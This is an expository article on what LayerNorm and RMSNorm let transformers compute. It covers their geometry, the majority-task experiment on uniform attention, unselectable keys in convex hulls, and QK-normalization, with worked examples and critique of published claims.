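# What LayerNorm and RMSNorm let a transformer compute

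## What LayerNorm and RMSNorm do to a vector

Layer normalization (LayerNorm) and root mean square normalization (RMSNorm) rescale the vectors inside a neural network. Nearly every transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, contains one or the other, usually dozens of times. Researchers adopted them because they make training faster and steadier. But both are also nonlinear, and a network can in principle compute with any nonlinear function it contains. There is a small, scattered literature on how far transformers use normalization this way.

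Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016) proposed LayerNorm in *Layer Normalization* to address problems with batch normalization, which standardizes each neuron's input using a mean and standard deviation computed over a small batch of training examples. Batch normalization needs batches that aren't too small. It also works poorly with recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time, because each step needs its own statistics and a test sequence may be longer than any in training. LayerNorm instead computes the mean and standard deviation over the neurons of a layer, separately for each example, so the computation is the same in training and in use. Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, guessed that subtracting the mean was unnecessary. They introduced RMSNorm, which omits that step, and reported running times 7 to 64 percent shorter. Zhang, Su and colleagues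 (2026), in *Sphere Retraction Normalizations*, call RMSNorm the de facto standard, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the Llama, Mistral and Qwen model families among its users.

### Where normalization sits in a transformer

A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector of d numbers for each one. In Meta's Llama-3-8B, d is 4,096. This vector is called the residual stream. Each layer computes an update from the stream and adds it back. Feed-forward layers process each token separately, and attention layers move information between tokens.

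Inside an attention layer, learned matrices turn each token's vector into a query, a key and a value. The score that one token gives another is the dot product of the first token's query with the second token's key, divided by a constant. A function called the softmax exponentiates the scores and divides each by their sum, which yields positive weights adding up to one, and the layer then averages the values with these weights. Equal scores give a plain average, or uniform attention. There is some freedom in what to call the key. Brody, Alon and Yahav (2023), in *On the Expressivity Role of LayerNorm in Transformers' Attention*, write the score for row vectors q and k as

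(qQ)(kK)ᵀ/√d = (qQKᵀ/√d)kᵀ,

where Q and K are the learned matrices. Both matrices now stand on the query's side, and the "key" is simply the vector k that entered the layer. If a normalization comes just before attention, whatever shape it forces on its outputs is therefore the shape of the set of keys.

The first transformers used post-norm placement, which normalizes the stream itself after each layer adds its output. Most later ones use pre-norm, which normalizes only the copy of the stream that each layer takes as input, with one last normalization before the matrix that produces the next-token scores. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (Kan, Li and colleagues, 2025) also describes a newer placement, peri-norm, which normalizes both the input and the output of each layer and is used in Olmo 2, Gemma 2 and Gemma 3. Pre-norm lets the vectors in the stream grow. *Geometric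 Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* (Gupta, Ozdemir and Anumanchipalli, 2024) reports that, when seven language models processed a million tokens of Wikipedia, the vectors lengthened from layer to layer, by very different amounts for different tokens. Normalization reduced the spread of those lengths by a factor of 10 to 100, depending on the model.

### The two formulas

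Let x be a vector with coordinates x₁, …, x_d, and let 𝟏 be the vector (1, 1, …, 1). LayerNorm needs the mean μ and the variance σ² of the coordinates:

μ = (x₁ + … + x_d)/d

σ² = ((x₁ − μ)² + … + (x_d − μ)²)/d

LayerNorm(x) = g ⊙ (x − μ𝟏)/√(σ² + ε) + b

RMSNorm needs only the mean of the squares:

RMSNorm(x) = g ⊙ x/√((x₁² + … + x_d²)/d + ε)

The symbol ⊙ means coordinate-by-coordinate multiplication. The gain g and the bias b are learned vectors that start at 𝟏 and zero, respectively. RMSNorm normally has no bias. Epsilon (ε) is a small fixed constant that prevents division by zero.

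Set the gain, bias and epsilon aside for a moment, and LayerNorm comes apart into two steps. The first is centring. Since μ = 𝟏ᵀx/d, subtracting the mean from every coordinate gives

x − μ𝟏 = x − (1/d)𝟏𝟏ᵀx = Px, with P = I − (1/d)𝟏𝟏ᵀ.

Centring multiplies a vector by a fixed matrix with 1 − 1/d on the diagonal and −1/d everywhere else. This matrix sends the all-ones vector 𝟏 to zero and leaves unchanged every vector whose coordinates sum to zero, so it is the orthogonal projection onto the hyperplane perpendicular to 𝟏.

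The second step is division by σ. The sum inside σ² is the squared length of Px, hence σ = ‖Px‖/√d, and

Px/σ = √d · Px/‖Px‖.

Whatever length the centred vector had, it now has length exactly √d. This is radial scaling: the vector slides along its own ray until it meets a sphere. RMSNorm does the same thing to x directly, because the root mean square of x is ‖x‖/√d. It follows that

LayerNorm(x) = RMSNorm(Px),

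which is how Ni, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Activation-Adjacent Layer Normalization*, define LayerNorm in the first place.

This identity means that the two operations share their nonlinear step and that LayerNorm adds only centring, a linear map with no learned parameters. Any linear layer just before the normalization could do the centring itself, and *Enjoy Your Layer Normalization with the Computational Efficiency of RMSNorm* (2026) uses this fact to make exact replacements of LayerNorm with RMSNorm in such places. If LayerNorm lets a transformer do something that RMSNorm does not, the difference must therefore come from centring, and anyone claiming such a difference should explain why the neighbouring weights could not have done the centring.

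### One vector, worked through

The vector x = (9, 1, 3, 3) has d = 4 coordinates and mean 4. Subtracting the mean gives (5, −3, −1, −1). The squares of these coordinates sum to 36 and average 9, so σ = 3 and LayerNorm returns (5/3, −1, −1/3, −1/3). RMSNorm uses the original coordinates, whose squares sum to 100. Their root mean square is 5, so the output is (1.8, 0.2, 0.6, 0.6). Both outputs have length √4 = 2, but they point in quite different directions. RMSNorm keeps all four coordinates positive, as they were in x, while LayerNorm preserves only the signs and relative sizes of their deviations from the mean.

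The table repeats the computation for three relatives of x.

| Input | LayerNorm | RMSNorm |
|---|---|---|
| (9, 1, 3, 3) | (1.67, −1, −0.33, −0.33) | (1.8, 0.2, 0.6, 0.6) |
| ten times as long: (90, 10, 30, 30) | (1.67, −1, −0.33, −0.33) | (1.8, 0.2, 0.6, 0.6) |
| 100 added to each coordinate: (109, 101, 103, 103) | (1.67, −1, −0.33, −0.33) | (1.05, 0.97, 0.99, 0.99) |
| deviations from the mean reversed: (−1, 7, 5, 5) | (−1.67, 1, 0.33, 0.33) | (−0.2, 1.4, 1, 1) |

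### Which inputs become the same

RMSNorm maps all positive multiples of a vector to one point. It forgets length and keeps direction, nothing more.

LayerNorm also discards length, along with any multiple of 𝟏 in its input. Brody and colleagues describe the combined effect geometrically. Let v be a unit vector whose coordinates sum to zero. Every vector in the plane containing v and 𝟏 has the form αv + β𝟏. Centring removes β𝟏, and radial scaling then takes αv to √d·v if α is positive and to −√d·v if α is negative. LayerNorm therefore maps the whole plane to two points, except for the all-ones line, where α = 0 and the bare formula divides zero by zero. In the example, v is (5, −3, −1, −1)/6, and all four inputs in the table lie in its plane. The first three have positive α and share an output, while the fourth has negative α and maps to the other point. Every vector off the all-ones line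 belongs to exactly one such plane, so this describes what LayerNorm does to the whole space.

RMSNorm's outputs fill a sphere of dimension d − 1, and LayerNorm's fill a sphere of dimension d − 2, because subtracting the mean removes one more dimension. For d = 3, LayerNorm's outputs form a circle. For d = 2, the only outputs are (1, −1) and (−1, 1), so the result depends only on which coordinate is larger.

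The same facts imply that some changes to the weights have no effect. Ba and colleagues showed that if LayerNorm acts on Wx, the output of a weight matrix W, then multiplying W by a positive number or adding the same row vector to all of its rows doesn't change LayerNorm's output. The multiplication only rescales Wx, and the addition only adds a multiple of 𝟏 to it.

Gupta and colleagues argue that LayerNorm's gain and bias cannot restore what the normalization removes, whereas batch normalization's can. Batch normalization removes one mean and one standard deviation per coordinate, 2d numbers in all, and these are the same for every input. Its gain and bias are also 2d numbers, so training can set them to undo the standardization completely if that works best. LayerNorm removes each vector's own mean and standard deviation, and no fixed set of parameters can restore them all.

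In a pre-norm transformer, normalization acts on a copy of the residual stream vector, so the original length and mean stay in the stream. But each layer takes only the normalized copy as input, so the length can act only indirectly. For example, when a layer adds an output of a given size, a long stream vector turns by a smaller angle than a short one.

### Gain, bias and epsilon

A gain of (2, 1, 1, 1) changes the LayerNorm output in the example to (10/3, −1, −1/3, −1/3), whose length is about 3.5. The outputs no longer share a length. Multiplying the coordinates of a sphere by different numbers stretches it into an ellipsoid, and the bias then moves the ellipsoid away from the origin. In the form that Kan and colleagues give, every output z of either operation satisfies

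((z₁ − b₁)/g₁)² + … + ((z_d − b_d)/g_d)² = d,

provided that no gain is zero (and with b = 0 for RMSNorm). For RMSNorm this describes the output set completely: an ellipsoid lined up with the coordinate axes, reaching √d·|gᵢ| along the i-th of them. LayerNorm's outputs meet a second condition as well, which centring leaves behind:

(z₁ − b₁)/g₁ + … + (z_d − b_d)/g_d = 0.

They therefore form a flat slice through the ellipsoid. Riechers (2024) points out in *Geometry and Dynamics of LayerNorm* that the gain tilts this slice, so the outputs minus the bias are perpendicular to the vector (1/g₁, …, 1/g_d) rather than to 𝟏. The slice is itself an ellipsoid of one dimension fewer, and its axes need not line up with the coordinates. Zhang and colleagues show that, for d of three or more, it stays round only if all the gains have the same absolute value. Nothing in training keeps the gains equal,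 so "LayerNorm puts its outputs on a sphere" is strictly true of a network at initialization but a simplification afterwards. The simplification is harmless for many arguments, since the next layer's weight matrix can absorb the gain.

Epsilon also makes the length of LayerNorm's output depend on the scale of the input. Before the gain, that length is √d·σ/√(σ² + ε), which is always less than √d. Riechers gives 10⁻⁵ as the default epsilon in the PyTorch library. With the example's σ = 3, the shortfall is less than one part in a million. If the input is a thousand times smaller, (0.009, 0.001, 0.003, 0.003), σ² falls to 0.000009, just under epsilon, and the output has length 1.38 instead of 2. So normalization maps positive multiples of a vector to one point only when they are well above the scale that epsilon sets, which matters for any network that has to amplify very small signals. A vector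 with all coordinates equal, for which the formula without epsilon is undefined, goes to zero.

None of this removes the tilted slice. *Dead Directions* (2026) observes that epsilon changes only the length of the centred vector, so a released LayerNorm model whose gains are all nonzero has exactly one direction missing from its normalized vectors. Anyone can compute that direction from the gains without running the model. RMSNorm has no such missing direction.

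### Why the operation stays nonlinear after training

Normalization is not linear, because doubling its input leaves its output unchanged, whereas a linear map would double the output. It is not a linear map plus a constant either. If f(x) = Ax + c and f(2x) = f(x) for every x, then Ax = 0 for every x, so f is constant, but normalization is not constant. In *On the Nonlinearity of Layer Normalization*, Ni, Guo and colleagues (2024) use a longer argument to show that LayerNorm is nonlinear, and they also prove a further result. They measure how tightly two classes of points cluster relative to the spread of all the points together, and prove that, under a mild condition, a LayerNorm between two linear layers can cluster them more tightly than any linear map can.

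After training, batch normalization uses a stored mean and standard deviation for each coordinate. It maps xᵢ to gᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ)/σᵢ + bᵢ, where everything except xᵢ is constant. Because this is a linear function of xᵢ plus a constant, engineers routinely fold it into the neighbouring linear layer without changing the function the network computes. They can't do this with the divisor in LayerNorm or RMSNorm, because it depends on the input vector.

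Ba and colleagues noted in 2016 that batch normalization with fixed statistics only reparameterizes the original network, while layer normalization does not. Their analysis focused on learning, though. It shows, for instance, that a given update turns a weight vector less as the vector grows longer, so normalization gradually lowers the effective learning rate. Most later work also focused on learning, and in 2023 Brody and colleagues described it as a common belief that LayerNorm's only role is to keep activations and gradients at a reasonable size. *Re-Examining LayerNorm*, a post from the AI safety company Conjecture, attributes the neglect of LayerNorm's computational role to history, since the operation was introduced to stabilize training and was not "supposed" to compute anything. The common belief may even be right about most of what normalization does in large models, but it does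 not follow from the mathematics, because an operation introduced to help training can still change which functions the network computes.

### Represent, learn, use

The claim that normalization makes a transformer more expressive can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

A claim that a network can compute a function may mean that the network can *represent* it, meaning that some setting of the weights computes it. Proofs and hand-built networks settle such claims. Ni and colleagues prove in their 2024 paper that, for any m points with any labels, some network made only of linear layers and LayerNorm classifies every point correctly, with a width of three neurons and a number of layers proportional to m. The theorem doesn't show that training would find those weights. Claims about representation can also be negative. A network that receives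 only the output of an exact RMSNorm cannot recover the length of the input vector, however large the network is and however long it trains.

They may mean that the function is easier to *learn*, so that training finds suitable weights in fewer steps or more reliably. The evidence for this comes from training runs with and without the component. Brody and colleagues use "expressivity" in their title, a word theorists usually use for what a model can represent, but they explain it as making certain functions easier to learn. That is the right reading for centring. They grant that a linear layer could do the projection, and they report that the effects show up mainly in small models.

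Or they may mean that trained models *use* the operation, so that an actual network's behaviour depends on it. Evidence for this has to come from measurements on trained networks, preferably ones that change or remove the operation and record what happens. In their best-known finding, Gupta and colleagues measured seven models, five with LayerNorm and two with RMSNorm, and found that the hidden vectors in all seven were nearly orthogonal to 𝟏 on average. They conclude that centring is redundant at inference. This seems fair as a description of how little centring changes a typical vector in these models, but it is weaker evidence that the models have learned anything about the all-ones direction. In 4,096 dimensions, a random vector is typically within about one degree of a right angle to any direction fixed in advance, so near-orthogonality is roughly what one would expect by default. The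 measurements were also made on finished models, so they don't settle whether centring helped during training.

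## Attending equally to every token: the majority experiment

Brody, Alon and Yahav make the main case that centring helps a transformer during training. They argue that when an attention head needs to take a plain average over all tokens, centring makes that average easier to learn. (An attention layer usually runs several attention computations, called heads, side by side.) They test this on a tiny transformer trained to find the most frequent token in a sequence.

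### Why centred keys allow a plain average

Suppose that a LayerNorm without gain or bias comes just before attention. The coordinates of every key k then sum to zero. A query along the all-ones direction, c𝟏 for some number c, gives each key the score

c𝟏 · k = c(k₁ + … + k_d) = 0,

whichever token the key came from. Equal scores mean uniform attention, so the head returns a plain average. The keys may change from one input to the next, or in the course of training, and this query will still average over them.

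RMSNorm gives no such guarantee. With the query (2, 2, 2, 2), every LayerNorm output in the previous section's table scores zero. The RMSNorm outputs (1.8, 0.2, 0.6, 0.6) and (1.05, 0.97, 0.99, 0.99) score 6.4 and 8, so the second token would get about five times the attention weight of the first.

The argument survives a learned gain and bias, though the query has to change. The gain tilts the slice that holds the keys, so each key minus the bias is perpendicular to (1/g₁, …, 1/g_d) instead of 𝟏. The query c(1/g₁, …, 1/g_d) therefore gives every key the score

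c(b₁/g₁ + … + b_d/g_d).

This number is usually not zero, but it is the same for every key, so attention is still uniform.

Another way to see this is to move the gain and bias into the next linear layer. If that layer computes Wz + a, we can replace W with W·diag(g) and a with a + Wb, as *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) does when preparing models for analysis. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) points out that the same folding works for the matrices an attention head uses to read its input. After folding, the normalization has no gain or bias of its own, and its outputs are perpendicular to 𝟏.

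The query above requires every gain to be nonzero. If some gᵢ is zero, averaging is even simpler, because coordinate i of every key equals bᵢ. A query that is zero everywhere except in coordinate i then gives all keys the same score. This works for RMSNorm too, so a single zero gain would give it a query direction that scores all keys equally, which LayerNorm already gets from centring.

### The majority task

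In the majority task, the model reads a sequence of tokens and must output the most frequent one at every position. For a, a, b, b, b, c, c, it should output b at all seven positions. If the three classes have value vectors v_a, v_b and v_c, a head that attends equally to every token outputs their average, (2v_a + 3v_b + 2v_c)/7, and the rest of the network only has to identify which vector has the largest share. Unequal attention distorts the shares. If one class has six tokens and another has five, the second gets the larger share when its keys score more than ln(6/5) ≈ 0.18 higher, unless later weights correct for the difference.

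Brody and colleagues trained a single-layer encoder, a transformer whose tokens can attend to positions both before and after them. It had one head, vectors of dimension d = 8 and 584 learnable parameters. Each sequence had 50 tokens from 20 classes, with 80,000 sequences used for training and 20,000 for testing. Training ran for 17,000 steps with batches of 6,000 sequences, and was repeated ten times with standard LayerNorm and ten times with a variant that skips centring, using different random seeds. Eight coordinates are too few to give each of the 20 classes its own, so the model also had to learn overlapping class vectors that still let it identify the most common class.

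Both versions learned the task, but the one without centring needed three times as many steps, and its test accuracy rose more slowly. Brody and colleagues also plotted the average angle between the queries and 𝟏 during training. With centring, the angle fell, as their argument implies. They show this as a curve and give no numbers in the text. For comparison, a random direction in eight dimensions typically makes an angle of between 70° and 110° with 𝟏. They hypothesise that the model with centring uses the fixed geometry of the keys, while the model without it has to learn to average from scratch.

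Majority suits a head that attends equally to every token, because the answer depends only on each token's share of the sequence. An average can't distinguish three tokens out of seven from six out of fourteen, but counting requires the total. *Counting and Algorithmic Generalization with Transformers* (Ouellette, Pfister and Jud, 2023) found that a standard one-layer encoder failed to learn to count, even on inputs like those in its training data.

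### Did the slower model use RMSNorm?

The experiment may not be a direct comparison of LayerNorm and RMSNorm, because the description of the slower variant is ambiguous. Brody and colleagues define it as LayerNorm with x in the numerator instead of x − μ𝟏, and the formula they refer to divides by the standard deviation. But they also liken the variant to Zhang and Sennrich's, which divides by the root mean square.

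The two divisors can behave very differently. Dividing x by its standard deviation gives a vector of length

√d · √(1 + μ²/σ²),

which grows with the mean. The vector (9, 1, 3, 3) comes out with length 3.3, and (109, 101, 103, 103), which has the same standard deviation, with length 69. RMSNorm gives both vectors length 2. If the code follows the formula literally, the variant has lost the fixed length of the keys as well as the centring, and either loss could have slowed it down. Only if the code divides by the root mean square is the threefold gap a comparison with RMSNorm. The paper's text doesn't settle which of these the slower model used, so the experiment is at best uncertain evidence against RMSNorm.

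### The same average from a zero query

A head can average tokens uniformly without any of this geometry. Yang, Watson and colleagues (2025) do this in *The Transformer Cookbook*, a collection of hand-built transformer components, by setting the query and key matrices to zero and the value matrix to the identity. Every score is then zero, whatever the tokens are, though setting the query matrix alone to zero would be enough. The transformer they use for this has no normalization.

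In their abstract, Brody and colleagues write that centring "allows" attention to create a query that attends to all keys equally. If they mean that LayerNorm adds to what a network can represent, as the wording suggests, they are wrong, because a network without LayerNorm can also attend equally. In their conference slides, they write more accurately that projection, their word for centring, "helps the model to learn to attend equally to all keys". Their experiment supports only this claim about learning, because the model without centring also solved the task eventually.

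It is less clear how centring would make the learning easier. For exactly uniform attention, a query must be perpendicular to the difference between any two keys. With 20 class vectors in general position, these differences span all eight dimensions, so only the zero query qualifies. Centred keys span only seven dimensions, so any multiple of 𝟏 qualifies. This extra freedom doesn't help much, because a query's component along 𝟏 has no effect on the scores of centred keys. With or without centring, training has to shrink the query in every direction in which the keys vary, and centring only cuts the number of these directions from eight to seven. It is not obvious why that should reduce the number of training steps by two thirds.

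The falling angle between the query and 𝟏 is weaker evidence than it looks, for much the same reason. The scores depend on the part of the query perpendicular to 𝟏, but the angle measures the length of that part relative to the component along 𝟏, which doesn't affect the scores. Before any gain is applied, the keys in the majority model have length √8, so a perpendicular part shorter than about 0.03 guarantees that no two scores differ by more than 0.18. A query of length 1 that lies only 10° from 𝟏 has a perpendicular part of length 0.17, more than five times the 0.03 limit.

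One can even remove the component along 𝟏 without changing what the model does. After folding in the gain and bias, *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* centres the weights that read from a LayerNorm, because the LayerNorm has already projected out that direction. Doing this to the key matrix of the trained majority model would leave every score the same but put every nonzero query, in Brody and colleagues' sense of the word, at exactly 90° to 𝟏. The attention weights would be better evidence that the head averages, but Brody and colleagues report only the angle.

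A simple control would be to fix the query matrix at zero from the start and train both versions again. If the gap disappeared, centring would have been helping the model learn to average. If the gap remained, there would have to be another cause. For example, the values come from the same normalized vectors as the keys, so centring changes what the head averages as well as the attention weights. *Enjoy Your Layer Normalization with the Computational Efficiency of RMSNorm* also warns that RMSNorm leaves the mean unconstrained, so activations may vary more from layer to layer. That could affect training speed even if every head had perfectly uniform attention.

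### Larger models

Brody and colleagues grant that a linear layer could do the centring, and they saw its effects mainly in small models. They suspect that, with a large hidden dimension, gradient descent finds other ways to compute majority and depends less on centring. They recommend using LayerNorm before attention, especially in small models that handle long sequences. This recommendation also rests on their other argument, that giving all keys the same length ensures that any key can receive the highest attention score.

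They end by asking why the keys should be perpendicular to 𝟏 rather than to a direction that each layer learns for itself. The averaging argument works for any direction along which all the keys have the same component, so it gives no reason to prefer 𝟏. A network can create such a direction by confining its token vectors to a hyperplane. Centring's only contribution is to provide one from the first training step.

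The paper reports majority results only for d = 8, and nobody seems to have repeated the task at a larger width. The nearest evidence comes from Gupta and colleagues, who measured the angles between hidden vectors and 𝟏 in seven trained language models. In Llama-3-8B, which uses RMSNorm, the vectors that enter attention have an average length of 29.5 and make an average angle of 90.15° with 𝟏, with a standard deviation of 0.15°. A query of length 1 along 𝟏 would give two such vectors scores that typically differ by about 0.1, so attention would be close to uniform even though the model does not centre the keys. This fits Brody and colleagues' suggestion that large models need centring less, at least for queries of modest length.

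GPT-2 XL, a LayerNorm model with d = 1,600, is the exception among the seven. Before normalization, its hidden vectors make an average angle of 101.5° with 𝟏, so centring removes a component about a fifth of their length. But Gupta and colleagues didn't measure queries, so we can't tell from the angles whether any head in GPT-2 XL, or in the other models, averages by pointing its query along 𝟏.

*Bug or Feature²* (2026) notes that developers of large language models have mostly stopped centring, although classical vision transformers still use LayerNorm. The success of language models with RMSNorm makes it hard to believe that attention at this scale needs centring to average. It doesn't prove that centring would have been useless to these models, since developers chose RMSNorm largely for speed and the models differ in many other ways.

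## Keys that attention can never rank first

Brody and colleagues make a separate argument for radial scaling. A head that picks out one token instead of averaging over all of them must give that token's key the highest score. When keys differ in length, some may never get the highest score, whatever the query. Brody and colleagues call these keys "unselectable" and argue that scaling all keys to the same length makes every key selectable. Their argument holds for the vectors that enter an attention layer, but it doesn't automatically hold for the lower-dimensional keys that a head compares.

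### A key inside the hull of the others

The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest convex region that contains them. In the plane, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. If a key k lies in the hull of the keys k₁, …, k_n, then it is a mixture of them,

k = λ₁k₁ + … + λ_n k_n,

where the shares λᵢ are not negative and add up to one. Scores are linear in the key, so every query q gives k the same mixture of the other keys' scores:

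q · k = λ₁(q · k₁) + … + λ_n(q · k_n).

If a key k lies in the convex hull of the other keys, its score against any query q is a weighted average of their scores. A weighted average cannot exceed the largest number in it, so at least one other key scores at least as high as k. If k lies strictly inside the hull and q is not zero, some other key scores higher. Moving k slightly in the direction of q raises its score but keeps it in the hull, so the best of the other keys must score at least as high as the moved point, and therefore higher than k.

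The converse also holds. If k lies outside the hull of the others, a hyperplane separates it from them, and a query perpendicular to that hyperplane and pointing toward k's side ranks k first.

In the simplest case, the keys lie on a line. *A Positional Realizability Theory of Length Generalization in Single-Head Attention* (2026) considers keys of the form (1, j), which encode only the token's position j. The score is then a constant plus a multiple of j, so only the first or last visible token can score higher than all the others. A head with these keys cannot rank the token just before the current one first.

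### Four keys in the plane

The keys (2, 0), (−1, 2) and (−1, −2) form a triangle. A shorter key, (0.2, 0.1), lies inside it and is the average of the three with weights 0.4, 0.325 and 0.275. The query (2, 1) points in the same direction as the short key, but the short key still ranks well below (2, 0). Rescaling every key to length √2, as RMSNorm does when d = 2, reverses the order of these two keys.

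| Key | Score with query (2, 1) | Key after scaling | Score with query (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 4 | (1.41, 0) | 2.83 |
| (−1, 2) | 0 | (−0.63, 1.26) | 0 |
| (−1, −2) | −4 | (−0.63, −1.26) | −2.53 |
| (0.2, 0.1) | 0.5 | (1.26, 0.63) | 3.16 |

Ranking matters even though attention averages with softmax weights instead of selecting the top key. If a key can never rank first, some other key always outscores it, so its weight stays below one half. In this example the limit is much lower. The short key's weight is greatest when the attention-weighted average of all the keys equals that key, which happens at a weight of 25.2 percent. No query of any length can give it more, and a plain average already gives it 25 percent. After scaling, the query (2, 1) gives the same key 57 percent, and (20, 10) gives it 97 percent.

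### Why fixed length is enough

If all keys lie on a sphere of radius r, any key without a duplicate can rank first, because a query equal to that key scores it highest. The query's dot product with that key is r², and its dot product with a different key at angle θ is r² cos θ, which is smaller.

A learned gain and bias don't prevent this, just as they don't prevent uniform attention. If no gain is zero, dividing each coordinate of the query by its gain restores the original order of the scores. A zero gain flattens the sphere and can put keys back inside the hull. Epsilon can also put keys inside the hull, because very short vectors remain shorter than the rest after normalization.

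The argument doesn't depend on centring, so RMSNorm works as well as LayerNorm. In two dimensions RMSNorm works better, because LayerNorm would map (2, 0), (−1, −2) and (0.2, 0.1) all to (1, −1), so they would always tie.

### How many keys a small model loses

To see whether this happens in practice, Brody and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia for 50,000 steps. The model was based on GPT-2, but with four layers, d = 8 and 414,000 parameters. They then ran it on 1,000 examples from SQuAD, a question-answering dataset, and counted the unselectable vectors among the inputs to each attention layer. They did the same for a model without the scaling step.

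| Unselectable keys (percent) | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model without scaling | 51.0 | 32.2 | 34.7 | 36.8 |
| Model with LayerNorm, before the operation | 44.8 | 28.5 | 22.3 | 26.1 |
| Model with LayerNorm, after the operation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The zeros follow from the geometry, so an untrained network would produce them too. The top row is more informative because it shows that the model without scaling didn't learn to arrange its vectors so that none lies inside the convex hull of the others, though in principle it could have.

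In Brody and colleagues' curves, the model without scaling also learned more slowly and had higher training and test loss. It's hard to attribute this to unselectable keys alone, because removing the scaling also lets activations vary freely in length, which could slow training by itself.

They also mark the unselectable words in some film reviews, including "talent", "power" and "entertainment", to show that important words can be among them. This doesn't show that any head needed to rank those words first. The reviews do suggest how much the problem depends on the number of keys. Each review is a sentence of a few dozen words at most, with only one or two unselectable in any layer. SQuAD's passages are paragraphs, and when that many keys share only eight dimensions, more of them can be unselectable.

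Brody and colleagues expect the problem to fade in larger models, because a vector is less likely to lie in the hull of others when there are more dimensions. A rough calculation supports this. If the coordinates of n keys are independent standard normal numbers, a key's dot product with itself is about d, while its largest dot product with any other key is about √(2d ln n). A key therefore ranks first when it is used as the query, once d is well above 2 ln n, which is about 14 for a thousand keys and 28 for a million. Trained vectors aren't random, but the thousands of dimensions in large models far exceed these values.

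### Words that a model can never predict

The theorem comes from work on the output layer. A language model scores each word in its vocabulary by the dot product of a final hidden vector with that word's own vector. In *Stolen Probability*, Demeter, Kimmel and Downey (2020) proved that a word whose vector lies inside the convex hull of the others can never be the most probable next word. They trained two types of recurrent language model with 50, 100 and 200 dimensions. In one type, 6,155 words had vectors inside the hull at 50 dimensions, 5,205 at 100 and 2,064 at 200.

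These counts are uncertain. An exact test was too slow above ten dimensions, so Demeter and colleagues used an approximate one and set its threshold so that at least 1,000 words would count as interior. In the larger model of the other type, the 500 most probable "interior" words reached a maximum probability of 40 percent on average, suspiciously close to the 50 percent that no interior word can exceed.

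Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, built an exact test for unpredictable words, those that no hidden vector can rank first. For each word, the test first searches for a hidden vector that ranks it first, starting from the word's own vector. If the search fails, a linear program decides whether such a vector exists. They found no unpredictable words in seven language models, including BERT and GPT-2. Of 143 translation models, 13 had some, but nearly all of these words were rare fragments or noise. For the language models, the search took fewer than 1.2 steps per word on average, so a word's own vector was usually close to one that ranks it first. For 10,000 random word vectors with more than 30 dimensions, Grivas and colleagues expect no unpredictable words. *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?*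 (2023) applied their code to two more language models and also found none.

Brody and colleagues used the same method to count unselectable keys. A model computes its keys anew for each input, so a token that is unselectable in one sentence may be selectable in the next. A trapped output word, by contrast, stays trapped in every context because word vectors are fixed weights.

### Inside a head, the sphere becomes a ball

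So far "key" has meant the whole vector that enters the attention layer, with the key matrix counted as part of the query. In a typical large model, a head's key matrix maps thousands of coordinates to 64 or 128. This confines the query to a subspace of 64 or 128 dimensions, which may not contain a query that ranks a given key first.

Suppose the four keys in the plane gain a third coordinate and become (2, 0, 1), (−1, 2, 0), (−1, −2, 0) and (0.2, 0.1, 2.22). All four have length √5, and scaling them by a common factor would give them RMSNorm's length of √3. In three dimensions, every one of them is selectable. But a head that reads only the first two coordinates gets the original triangle with (0.2, 0.1) inside it, so the head cannot select that key. In general, projecting a sphere to fewer dimensions gives a solid ball, possibly stretched, and any finite set of points can be the projection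 of points on a sphere. Normalizing the input of an attention layer therefore does not guarantee that every key is selectable in a head with fewer dimensions than the stream.

The zeros in the table don't rule out this objection, because Brody and colleagues counted unselectable keys at the input of the attention layer, not inside each head. The objection might not apply to their small model, but that depends on its number of heads, which is unclear. They don't list it among the settings they changed from GPT-2, yet GPT-2's twelve heads cannot divide eight coordinates evenly. If the model had a single head, its keys could keep all eight dimensions, and the zeros would also hold inside the head. With two or more heads, each would have at most four dimensions, and some keys could again be unselectable.

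For large models, the estimate for random keys is still reassuring, since 64 is well above 28. But it is probably too optimistic, because the keys in a trained head may vary mainly along a few directions. Counting the interior keys in the heads of a large trained model would show whether it is, but no one seems to have done this.

An interior key may not be a defect. A head may never need to rank a comma first, and giving the comma a short key is an easy way to ensure that it doesn't. *Attention's forward pass and Frank-Wolfe* (2025) analyses an idealized form of attention in which a small number of extreme tokens govern the dynamics anyway.

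### Normalizing queries and keys inside the head

Many recent models apply a further normalization after the projection. Henry, Dachapally and colleagues (2020), in *Query-Key Normalization for Transformers*, divided each head's queries and keys by their lengths just before taking dot products. The usual version today, QK-norm, uses RMSNorm. *DNT* (2025) writes the resulting key as

k′ = √d_h · γ ⊙ (W_K x)/‖W_K x‖,

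where d_h is the number of dimensions in the head, W_K is the key matrix and γ is a learned gain. The keys now lie on a sphere or ellipsoid in the space where the head compares them, so every distinct key can rank first again. Only the keys need this treatment. *QUEST* (2026) normalizes them and leaves the queries alone. Centring is no more useful here than before: *Theoretical Analysis of Hierarchical Language Recognition and Generation by Transformers* (2024) proves that LayerNorm and RMSNorm are equally expressive in this position.

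Developers adopted QK-norm for stability, not to make keys selectable. Attention scores can grow during training until the softmax puts almost all its weight on one token. According to *Controlling changes to attention logits* (2025), QK-norm prevents such large scores and allows higher learning rates. *Large Language Models without QK-Normalization* (Tao, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) lists OLMo 3 and Qwen 3 among the models that use it. *QK-Normed MLA* (Han, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares it with QK-Clip, which shrinks the query and key weights whenever the largest score passes a threshold. In 400-million-parameter models, QK-norm gave lower training loss throughout. The QK-norm model also remained stable at a deliberately excessive learning rate that made the QK-Clip model break down after 884 steps.

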